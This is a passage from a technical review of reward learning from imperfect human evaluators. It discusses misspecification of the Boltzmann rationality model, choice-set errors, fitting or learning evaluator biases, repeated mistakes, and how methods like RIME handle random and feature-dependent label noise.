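The theorems also assume that exactly one θ fits the data best, and they measure distance between parameters instead of regret. Skalse and Abate (2024) object to both in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, because several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well and distance can be a poor guide to how a trained system will act. Suppose A is truly worth 0.01 and B is worth 0. A learned reward of 0 for A and 0.01 for B is very close to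 the true reward by distance, but a system that maximises it will choose B. A learned reward of 100 for A and 0 for B is much further away but leads to the right choice.

Hong and colleagues avoided using regret because people often want to apply a reward function in new environments, and in some of these a small disagreement between rewards causes a large loss. They could not bound that loss without knowing the environment. Their assumption about uniqueness is easier to defend when the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with a correct model of the person, the leftover ambiguity is harmless in the environment where learning took place, but safe transfer to another environment is not guaranteed.

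*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on regret when preferences from several sources depart from the ideal by a limited total amount. Both bounds grow in the same way with that amount. To apply these bounds, however, a developer would have to know the amount. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, lists the question of when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward model among the field's most important open problems.

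### Which deviations are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly how a person's behavior can depart from the Boltzmann formula before a learner that assumes the formula infers the wrong reward. They assume unlimited data and a learner that can represent any reward. The answer depends on what the learned reward has to get right.

The formula can describe the person quite inaccurately and still lead to the right optimal behaviour. The person must take every action with some positive probability, and must take the best action in each state more often than any other. (Actions tied for best must be equally common.) Within those limits, the probabilities can be anything. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a person picks them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The learner will wrongly rank the third option above the second,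 but will still rank the first highest.

A learned reward that identifies the best option is enough for a system that always takes that option. It may not be enough for a language model, because the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model leaves some probability on lower-ranked answers, so their order matters too. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the real evaluator can differ from the assumed one only in β, which sets how reliably the evaluator favors better options, and β must be the same in every state. Evaluators who judge mathematics carefully and poetry carelessly break this condition.

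The first result does not cover the earlier example, in which A won most of its comparisons with both rivals but the fitted model still ranked B first. Skalse and Abate assume that some reward function reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, and no set of scores can reproduce the three win rates in that example.

Treating an evaluator's biases as random noise is still much safer than assuming the evaluator chooses perfectly. A learner that assumes every observed choice is optimal has no guarantee if the evaluator deviates from optimal choices even slightly.

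In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate replace the yes-or-no question with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike, about 0.5 when they are nearly unrelated, and 1 when they rank policies in opposite orders. Unlike parameter distance, it puts both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed γ or the assumed environment dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

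Suppose, for example, that a traveller can go straight to a destination or pass through a halfway point. Take any reward function, add 890 to the step into the halfway point, and subtract 1,000 from the step out of it. For a person with a discount factor γ of 0.89, the detour is worth the same as before, because 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which of the two rewards they have. But for a system with a γ of 0.90, the detour is now worth 10 less, which may be enough to change its route.

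Hong and colleagues' bound for myopia shrinks smoothly to zero. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's result because the two papers make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including strange ones with offsetting rewards of 890 and 1,000, and one bad case rules out a guarantee. In the gridworlds, only the value of the goal was unknown, so offsetting rewards were impossible. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some reward functions in advance might restore a guarantee, as long as the true reward is not among them. A large neural network can represent almost any reward, so the practical risk depends on which rewards its training tends to find, and neither analysis establishes that.

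When evaluators compare complete answers, each judgement concerns a single step, so the discount factor γ and the transition dynamics mostly don't matter. Another of the 2024 results still applies: under the Boltzmann formula, a very weak preference and its opposite both produce nearly random choices, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that setting a minimum size for the reward function as a whole does not remove this problem.

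### Being wrong about the options

A learner can have the right formula and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

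Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four gridworlds containing lava, and gave the robot an incorrect set of the routes each person had considered. They measured regret against a robot given the correct set, so regret could be negative if a mistake happened to help. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, but the average differed greatly between kinds.

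When the best route was open to the person and the robot imagined too many alternatives, average regret was −0.04. When the robot imagined too few, it was 0.04. The figures have opposite signs because swapping the real and imagined sets of options reverses the sign of the regret, provided the person would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when the original and swapped cases are equally likely.

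The worst results came when the person could not take the best route and the robot also overlooked some of the routes that the person had rejected. Average regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included every route the person had considered. Suppose someone must choose between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list omits the other bad route and includes only shorter, safer ones, the person appears to have picked the worst route available. The robot then infers that they like lava and long journeys, when they actually dislike both. The 2.06 average comes from only 24 simulated cases, and a few extreme ones, with regret as high as 24.7, raise it considerably.

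Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming the evaluator had too many options rather than too few, since that makes the reversal less likely. Comparisons between two answers avoid most of the problem, because the learner is given the same two answers the evaluator was shown. The problem could return if an evaluator reads only the first paragraph of each answer, because the evaluator is then choosing between two openings while the learner treats the choice as a judgement of two whole answers.

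### Changing the evaluator to fit the formula

A developer can try to make real evaluators behave more like the assumed one, instead of making the assumed one more realistic. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

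The usual assumption is that people prefer the path with the higher total reward. An alternative is that they prefer the path with the better decisions. Suppose one three-move path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, for a total of −2, and another heads straight for the destination without arriving, for a total of −3. The total favours the first path and decision quality favours the second. (The researchers call the shortfall in decision quality "regret", but it describes a path that a person is judging, not the loss from training on a learned reward.)

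They tried showing people the relevant quantity on screen, training people to work it out, and rewording the question. The reworded question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for decision quality. Control groups saw a neutral question and had no special training. The table shows whether judgements moved significantly toward the intended model, and whether a reward learned under that model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than one learned from the control group.

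| Intervention | People per group | Intended model | Judgements moved? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | 39 to 43 | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity on screen | 39 to 43 | Decision quality | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Total reward | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | 10 | Decision quality | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
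| Training, then a new game | 10 | Decision quality | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | 9 | Total reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | 9 | Decision quality | No | Yes |

Showing people the quantity on screen had a clear effect, but developers can't do this in practice, because a developer who could calculate the quantity would already know the reward. Training people is more realistic, though its effect was weakest when they learned to calculate decision quality in one game and then had to judge another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these people reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. The control group's judgements also fitted decision quality fairly well already, so there was less room for improvement.

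Rewording the question is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effects are the hardest to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards along a path and the prospects at its end. Judgements did not move significantly toward a model that combines the two, but they unintentionally moved significantly toward decision quality.

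In the case where training made the learned reward worse, people followed the total-reward model more closely, as intended, but their judgements then carried too little information to determine the reward. Total reward doesn't depend on where a path leads after it ends, so the learner can remain uncertain even when evaluators follow the rule perfectly. A closer match between the assumed and real evaluators helps only if the assumed evaluator's choices reveal what the learner needs to know.

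The evidence that the learned rewards improved is also weaker than the evidence that people's judgements changed. The researchers assessed the rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test. They did test the judgements, but they treated up to 50 answers from one person as separate observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiments changed which quantity people judged, in a game whose rules they knew, and did not try to remove a bias such as a preference for length. The difference between total reward and decision quality also largely disappears when an evaluator judges a single answer from a language model.

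## Is one fitted noise level enough for a biased person?

A developer who can't change the evaluators can keep the Boltzmann formula and adjust its one parameter, β. A biased person makes more mistakes than an unbiased one, so a lower β may describe that person better, even though it doesn't capture the direction of the mistakes.

Two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether one fitted noise level is enough for a biased person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than not learning from them at all. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that it works fairly well for some biases, provided the learner measures β beforehand.

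### Biases as faulty planning

Chan and colleagues simulated people because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person, or check an inferred reward against what that person truly wants. Their starting point is the Bellman update, a calculation that finds the best plan by working out how good it is to be in each state:

new V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. A state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The planner starts with a guess for each state's value and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. A bias is then a change to one part of the formula.

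| Bias | Change to the update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Lowers γ, or stops after a few repetitions | With γ at 0.5, a reward of 8 three steps away counts as 1 |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales | With n at 2, an 80% chance of success feels like 94% |
| Optimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales | With ω at 1, a coin toss between outcomes worth 1 and 0 feels like a 73% chance of the better one |
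| Loss aversion | Takes logarithms of gains and losses, and multiplies losses by c | With c at 2, losing 3 hurts twice as much as gaining 3 pleases |
| Extremal bias | Puts the most intense reward in place of the sum | Rewards of 5, 0 and 0 seem better than 3, 3 and 3 |

Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner watched a person take up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs about 64 candidate reward functions. It was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that ignored the person and considered all 64 candidates equally likely would score log 64, or about 4.2. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 10 could do worse than that.

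For example, a person on a grid who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. The learner's model treats the person as having compared both rewards, so it infers that the small one is worth nearly as much as the large one.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias did much better than the Boltzmann learner even when it was wrong about the bias's strength. Some simulated people were myopic because they discounted future rewards heavily (a low γ), and others because they stopped planning after a fixed number of steps. A learner that mistook either kind of myopia for the other still did better than one that assumed random error.

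A bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. In a simulated driving task, a driver wants to merge between two slower cars without losing speed, and the learner has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 (log 4) expected from guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. The loss fell to 0.690, about the same as if the learner had ruled out two of the four weights. But the learner was given the exact number of steps each driver planned ahead, and no developer has that kind of information about an evaluator.

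### Measuring β on calibration tasks

Ghosal and colleagues kept the Boltzmann formula but measured β instead of assuming it. Their simulated people guided a robot across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or deciding when to stop the robot. The reward depended on the colours of the squares.

For calibration, each person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. The learner picked the β that made those 20 responses most likely. For example, if someone sees 20 pairs of options that differ by 1 in reward and picks the better option 15 times, the best-fitting β is log(15/5), or about 1.1. The learner then had to infer an unknown reward from five responses about it. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where zero is the regret of a system that knows the true reward and one is the regret of a system that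 acts at random.

When the simulated people followed the formula, the learner with a fitted β did about as well as one given the true value. A learner with β fixed at one did much worse when people were more careless than that value implies.

The researchers then changed the Bellman update to give people myopia, extremal bias or optimism. When the learner used demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism, and a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better still. When people had both moderate myopia and extremal bias, the average regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

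The type of feedback also matters. Optimism distorts a person's beliefs about what will happen next, which affects someone planning a route but not someone comparing two finished routes. Myopia can affect comparisons too, if the person gives too little weight to what happens late in each route. Fitting β substantially improved inference from myopic comparisons, though even the exact model recovered the reward well only for a narrow range of γ. Fitting β made little difference for decisions about when to stop the robot.

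### Why overestimating β is worse

If the true β is unknown, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. They support this with three propositions.

According to Proposition 1, when a person makes the best choice, the true reward is among the best explanations of that choice, whatever β the learner assumes. This claim is too strong, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If A is truly better than B by 0.1, a candidate reward that puts A ahead by 1 makes the choice of A more likely than the true reward does, at every positive β. A weaker version holds for two options. At any positive β, rewards that favour the chosen option explain the choice better than rewards that favour the other, so a low β doesn't lead the learner to favour the wrong option.

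According to Proposition 2, a higher β makes the learner more confident. The proof compares a β of zero, where the choice doesn't change the learner's initial beliefs, with the limit as β approaches infinity, where the learner rules out every reward under which the chosen option was not the best.

Proposition 3 shows why that confidence is dangerous. If the person picks an option worse than the best one by d, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β·d) under the true reward. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options that differ by 1. With a β of 1, the learner gives this choice a probability of 27% under the true reward, so the mistake is weak evidence against that reward. With a β of 10, the probability is 0.0045%, so a single mistake nearly rules it out.

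Another experiment suggests that assuming too little noise can do much more harm than assuming too much. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, inferred rewards from simulated people in gridworlds and measured how much of the maximum reward a system could then earn. For noisy but unbiased people, a learner that assumed perfect choice earned 8.5%, against 90.7% for one that assumed noise. For people who chose perfectly, a learner that assumed noise earned 73.9%, against 87.3% for one that assumed perfect choice. Wrongly assuming perfect choice therefore lowered the reward by 82 percentage points, compared with 13 for wrongly assuming noise.

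In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β barely affected regret but still made the learned reward values less accurate. It can also lead a learner to request the wrong kind of feedback. When people are careless, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, because a demonstration has many uninformative options they could choose by mistake, while a well-chosen comparison has only two options, both informative. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons, with a β of 10, and poor at demonstrations, with a β of 0.1. A learner that assumed a β of 1 for both requested too few comparisons.

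### When one number can stand in for a bias

Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β for each possible reward function, assuming unlimited data, to find out why fitting β worked for myopia but not for optimism. For myopic people, β hardly changed between reward functions, so a value measured on calibration tasks carried over to new tasks. It varied more for optimistic people.

A preference for longer answers can cause this instability. Suppose again that an evaluator has a β of 1 and that every 100 extra words add 0.5 to an answer's appeal. In each calibration pair, one answer is better by 1 and the lengths differ by 300 words. If the better answer is longer in half of the pairs, the evaluator picks it 65% of the time, and the fitted β is 0.62. If the better answer is always shorter, the evaluator picks it only 38% of the time, and the fitted β is −0.5. The same evaluator seems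 to make more random errors in the first set of pairs and to prefer worse answers in the second. Using 0.62 doesn't correct the ranking either, because changing β only rescales the inferred gaps.

Ghosal and colleagues also checked whether the Boltzmann formula could be used to tell different rewards apart. For a biased person with a known reward, they used KL divergence to measure how well the formula reproduced the person's behaviour when it was given each of many other rewards. If some rewards fit much better than others, the learner can use those differences to help infer the person's reward. All the rewards fitted about equally badly under strong optimism, and about equally well under extreme myopia (γ = 0.1). In both cases, fitting β failed to match the exact model.

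The myopic case is more troubling for a developer because both checks would have looked reassuring. The formula described the person's behaviour almost perfectly, and β was stable across rewards. Extremal bias gave a similar result. β varied little at every strength of the bias, and it was most stable at some of the strengths where the fitted learner fell short. A poor fit or an unstable β is a useful warning, but passing both checks doesn't show that the learner has found the right reward.

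### What seven people can show

Ghosal and colleagues also ran the comparison with real people. Seven participants, aged 21 to 58, each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The rewards stayed on screen, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to maximise. For each reward in turn, they fitted β to the person's responses on the other four and then inferred the fifth, which gave 35 trials in total.

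| Feedback | Fitted β compared with a β of one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses which to request | Lower regret | 0.0001 |

The p-values were calculated as if the 35 trials were independent, but each person contributed five, and those five shared most of their calibration data. With seven independent people, a test that counts only whether each person's average regret rose or fell can't give a p-value below 0.016, even if all seven improved. The large effect when the learner chose its own questions is probably real for this task, but a sample of seven can't show how much β varies in a wider population, or whether some kinds of people would be worse off with a fitted value.

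The study also provides little evidence about bias. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the robot keep sliding if the player didn't press a key in time. Many of the resulting errors were probably slips, which a noise model should handle well. Comparisons had no time limit, and participants answered them almost perfectly, so fitting β could not help much. Evaluators of language models mostly give comparisons, but those comparisons are often much harder than the ones in the study.

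### How far do the studies disagree?

Both studies found that an accurate model of the bias beats the Boltzmann formula. They disagree about how bad the formula is, and part of the difference comes from β. Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10, which suits someone who rarely makes mistakes. When Ghosal and colleagues raised their assumed β from 1 to 5 for myopic demonstrations, the unfitted learner fell further behind the fitted one, and the gap narrowed when they lowered it to 0.5. A high fixed β therefore moves Ghosal and colleagues' results toward those of Chan and colleagues.

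The choice of measure also matters, because log loss penalizes overconfidence even when the overconfidence doesn't change a decision. Suppose one of two options is better by 1, and the learner initially has no idea which. It watches an evaluator make ten choices. The evaluator picks the better option 60% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4.

| Method | Average log loss | Average regret |
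|---|---|---|
| No inference | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| β of 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| β of 10 | 4.84 | 0.27 |

Regret here is the reward lost by picking the option that seems better, with ties broken by a coin toss. Both learners favor whichever option won more of the ten choices, so they make the same decisions and have the same regret. But about one time in six, the worse option wins more often, and the learner with a β of 10 is then almost certain of the wrong answer. Its log loss is worse than if it had learned nothing, even though its regret improved as much as the correctly calibrated learner's.

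A similar gap between measures appears in Chan and colleagues' driving task, where they also tried a standard method that returns a single best estimate of the reward. As the driver's planning horizon rose from three steps to seven, the similarity between the inferred and true weights fell from 0.999 to 0.350. The score of a car that acted on the inferred reward fell only from 0.939 to 0.856, on a scale where 1 is optimal. The method started its search at the true weights, which may have inflated all of these figures.

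Overconfidence does raise regret when the learner has other evidence. Suppose it initially assigns a 95% probability to A being better, then sees a single choice of B. That probability falls only to 93% with a β of 0.4, but to almost zero with a β of 10. This is how Ghosal and colleagues could find large effects of β on regret, even though the simple example has none.

The two studies also simulated different kinds of people. Those in Chan and colleagues' main tests always took the action that looked best under their bias, so they repeated the same mistake each time they returned to a state, and the learner counted every repetition as new evidence. Ghosal and colleagues' biased people also chose noisily, with a β of one, so some of their errors were random. Neither study fitted β to Chan and colleagues' simulated people and reported both measures, so we don't know how much each difference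 contributes. The reported results are compatible. Fixing β at a high value is dangerous when the person is biased, and fitting it removes much of the overconfidence but not the bias.

Fitting a single β may change even less for a language model's reward model. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their candidate rewards the same overall size, so β had an effect separate from the rewards' size. If a reward model's scores can be any size, β only rescales them. Fitting β is most useful when data are scarce or when a learner combines sources that differ in reliability.

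Evaluators of language models differ. *PEBS* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who may not match any real person, and it estimates separate calibration parameters for each rater. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with each piece of feedback.

### Learning the bias from data

If one noise level can't capture a person's bias, a learner might try to infer how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even after watching the person in many environments, the learner could not separate their planning from their reward without some assumption about what they want or how well they pursue it.

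Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions would be enough. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning by predicting what the person will do, given a map and a reward function. They could then infer the person's reward by adjusting it until the predictions matched the person's behaviour. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. In one version, the learner was also given the true reward for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the other, it was given no true rewards but started from a network that planned almost perfectly, on the assumption that people are close to optimal.

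They used twelve kinds of simulated people, half of which also chose noisily. Some were hyperbolic discounters, who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but take the $100 once it is available immediately. Naive discounters don't foresee this change of mind, while sophisticated ones plan around it. The table shows what percentage of the maximum reward a system could earn using the inferred reward.

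| Simulated person | Assumes only noise | Learns planning, some rewards known | Learns planning, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, no bias | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy and myopic | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Noisy and underconfident | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy, naive hyperbolic | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy, sophisticated hyperbolic | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
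| Average of all twelve | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Treating myopia or underconfidence as noise gave results here as good as those for people with no bias. Treating hyperbolic discounting as noise lowered the results by 13 to 16 percentage points, and only the learner with access to known rewards recovered that loss. The average overstates the benefit of learning a bias because it includes six kinds of people who didn't choose noisily. The noise model did poorly with all six, including the one with no bias.

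The assumption that people are close to optimal was essential. When the network started from random settings and learned the planning and the rewards together, the average fell to 2.6%.

Shah and colleagues found that the network's inaccuracy lost more reward than learning the bias gained. For a person who planned perfectly, a learner with an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, and one with a learned planner earned about 87%. Even for the five kinds of biased people without noise, the exact algorithm did better than the planner trained on known rewards, although it ignored their biases. But it also ignored noise, and for some noisy people it earned only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that better networks might change these results. Training the planner this way would still require knowing the true reward in most of the tasks, which would rarely be possible in practice.

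A middle option is to specify the type of bias and learn only its strength, which Chan and colleagues' results support. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried this with 1,000 simulated drivers who tended to overlook traffic cones, ice or parked cars. From 125 drives by each driver, they could estimate a tendency to ignore cones fairly well, but were less able to estimate the far more dangerous tendency to ignore parked cars. In their model, drivers pay attention to whatever matters most for the plan, and this largely hid the bias. The most harmful biases may therefore be the hardest to estimate from behaviour.

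Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, learned a bias, limited foresight, from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. They estimated how far ahead each person planned in each situation. Their method predicted pedestrians' actions with 65% accuracy and drivers' with 72%, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

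The learned rewards changed much less. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Modelling limited foresight may have better captured how people act without much changing the estimate of what they want. Both methods may also have got the rewards wrong in the same way, which Kim and colleagues could not check because they had no independent record of what each person valued. A simple imitation model with no reward predicted actions better than either method.

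### Mistakes that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object to another part of the noise assumption, that each mistake is independent of the last. In their example, someone with three routes to work takes the slightly longer route A four days in a row. If the learner already knows that the person just wants to get there quickly, the Boltzmann formula predicts the shortest route as confidently on the fifth day as on the first.

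Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the formula to whole policies instead of single choices. A policy π, which specifies how the person behaves in every state, has a probability proportional to exp(β·J(π)), where J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but they assume the person picks one policy and sticks to it. Each observed action makes the learner assign more probability to policies that would produce it, so after four days of route A, it predicts route A again. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate this distribution with a neural network because there are too many policies to list.

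The test used recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann formula predicted players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution had used no human data beforehand, but it adapted to each player within about three minutes and predicted almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other players.

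The Boltzmann formula failed less badly than it first appears. Most recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those out, the formula predicted better, though still worse than the policy distribution. They also set β to 10, rather than fitting it to the recordings, because lower values produced simulated players who scored almost nothing. A fitted β would have done no worse than chance on the data used to fit it, since setting β to zero gives chance predictions.

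Skalse and Abate showed that a person can depart a long way from the formula and still lead a learner to the right optimal behaviour, as long as they take the best action more often than any other. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they argue that no learner could use the formula to infer the right reward if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. The route-to-work example would fail Skalse and Abate's condition, because the person never takes the best route.

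Their method also hasn't yet been tried on the harder problem of inferring an unknown reward, which they left to future work. In *Overcooked*, everybody knows that the aim is to deliver soup, so a repeated detour must be a mistake. When the reward is unknown, someone who takes route A every day may do so out of habit or because they like the view. Their experiments, like those of Chan, Ghosal, Shah and their colleagues, also date from before 2025 and use small control tasks, with no evaluators judging text.

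## Does the pattern of wrong labels matter more than their number?

Studies of unreliable evaluators usually describe them by the share of labels they get wrong. That share is enough if the errors are random, because flipping labels at a fixed rate shrinks every gap in reward predictably. But real errors probably cluster, for instance on pairs that look alike or where an important detail is easy to miss.

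Suppose an evaluator judges 100 pairs. The better option is ahead by 3 in 60 of them and by only 0.1 in the other 40. If the evaluator gets all 40 close pairs wrong and the rest right, the misjudged gaps add up to 4. If the 40 mistakes are instead spread evenly across all 100 pairs, 24 fall on pairs with a gap of 3, and the total is about 74.

### Simulated evaluators who make mistakes

Lee and colleagues' B-Pref benchmark gave researchers a standard set of fallible evaluators. Besides the two described earlier, one skips a pair when both clips are poor, one calls near-ties equal, and one is short-sighted and gives less weight to the earlier moments of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of this evaluator's weight. The evaluators that skip pairs or call ties never prefer the worse clip, and on a hard walking task they were sometimes more useful than a perfect evaluator.

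In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the short-sighted evaluator with PEBBLE, a standard learning algorithm that does not check for errors. For a simulated two-legged robot called Walker, the average return (the total true reward per attempt) was 877 with a perfect evaluator and 763 with the short-sighted one. For a four-legged robot, the returns were almost the same, at 620 and 623 respectively. When a robot walks steadily, the end of a clip looks much like the beginning, so ignoring the beginning probably does little harm.

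Later studies mostly used the evaluator that errs at a fixed rate, partly because it had hurt performance so much in B-Pref. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which describes a method for training language models on unreliable comparisons, still tests robustness by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 5% to 30% of pairs.

When errors are random, the number of wrong labels clearly matters. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, also called RIME, learned from 500 comparisons in Walker. Its return was 909 when 10% of labels were wrong, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. At 30%, doubling the number of comparisons raised the return to 741.

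### How RIME finds suspect labels

RIME computes the KL divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. When a label has a clear winner, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label, which is also the training loss.

Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ. The model then gives every correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so it gives every wrong label at most 1 − exp(−ρ). The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

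−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

If correct labels have a loss of at most ρ = 0.1, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35, so any threshold between the two values separates them perfectly. RIME estimates ρ from the largest loss among the labels it accepted at the last update, then adds a margin that shrinks during training, so the threshold is looser at first. It ignores labels whose loss is above the threshold, unless the model gave the label a probability below 1 in 1,000. In that case, RIME reverses the label and trains on it.

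RIME works well when the errors are random. With 30% of labels flipped in Walker, Cheng and colleagues report an average return of 741 for RIME, compared with 431 for PEBBLE and 425 for PEBBLE with label smoothing.

But the assumption about correct labels fails for close pairs. If the model gives one clip a 52% chance of winning, the correct label has a loss of 0.65 and the wrong one a loss of 0.73. No threshold can reliably separate them, so most errors on pairs the model is unsure about will pass the filter.

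A consistent bias can make the filter discard correct labels. The earlier evaluator adds 0.5 to an answer's appeal for every 100 words. If the worse of two answers is 1,000 words longer and the true gap is 1, this evaluator picks the better answer only 1.8% of the time. Once the reward model has learned this pattern, those correct labels have a loss of about 4, so a filter with a threshold of 2.35 would discard them.

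### Errors that depend on the pair

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on feature-dependent errors, which are wrong labels whose probability varies with measurable features of the pair. With uniform errors, the chance of a flip is the same for every pair. The other patterns concentrate the flips on particular pairs:

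| Pattern | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|
| Distance | Clips with similar states and actions |
| Encoded distance | Clips that a neural network represents similarly |
| Magnitude | Clips that differ in the force applied at the robot's joints |
| Uncertainty | Clips to which the current reward model gives similar scores |
| Hybrid (three versions) | Pairs that rank high on a weighted mix of uncertainty and one of the first three |
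| Adversarial | Pairs where the wrong label agrees best with the reward model |

Most of these patterns determine where errors occur but, unlike a preference for length, don't consistently favour one kind of clip. The uncertainty pattern also produces more errors on close pairs than an undecided person would. At an error rate of 40%, it reverses every label among the 40% of pairs with the closest scores, whereas a person who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time.

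Li and colleagues used a scripted evaluator that always preferred the better clip, and corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels. They tested three locomotion tasks, Walker, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Quadruped (a four-legged one), and ran each condition five times. The table shows RIME's average return, out of a maximum of 1,000, and the standard deviation for some of the error patterns.

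| Task, error rate | Uniform | Distance | Magnitude | Uncertainty | Distance hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 30% | 363 ± 177 | 517 ± 228 | 625 ± 94 | 498 ± 130 | 369 ± 169 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 ± 104 | 360 ± 166 | 271 ± 221 | 113 ± 125 | 170 ± 170 |
| HalfCheetah, 30% | 473 ± 83 | 381 ± 106 | 440 ± 86 | 182 ± 114 | 295 ± 132 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309 ± 102 | 270 ± 161 | 114 ± 68 | 2 ± 5 | 0 ± 0 |
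| Quadruped, 30% | 313 ± 194 | 214 ± 135 | 216 ± 70 | 195 ± 118 | 156 ± 129 |
| Quadruped, 40% | 102 ± 25 | 89 ± 53 | 107 ± 56 | 120 ± 93 | 91 ± 46 |

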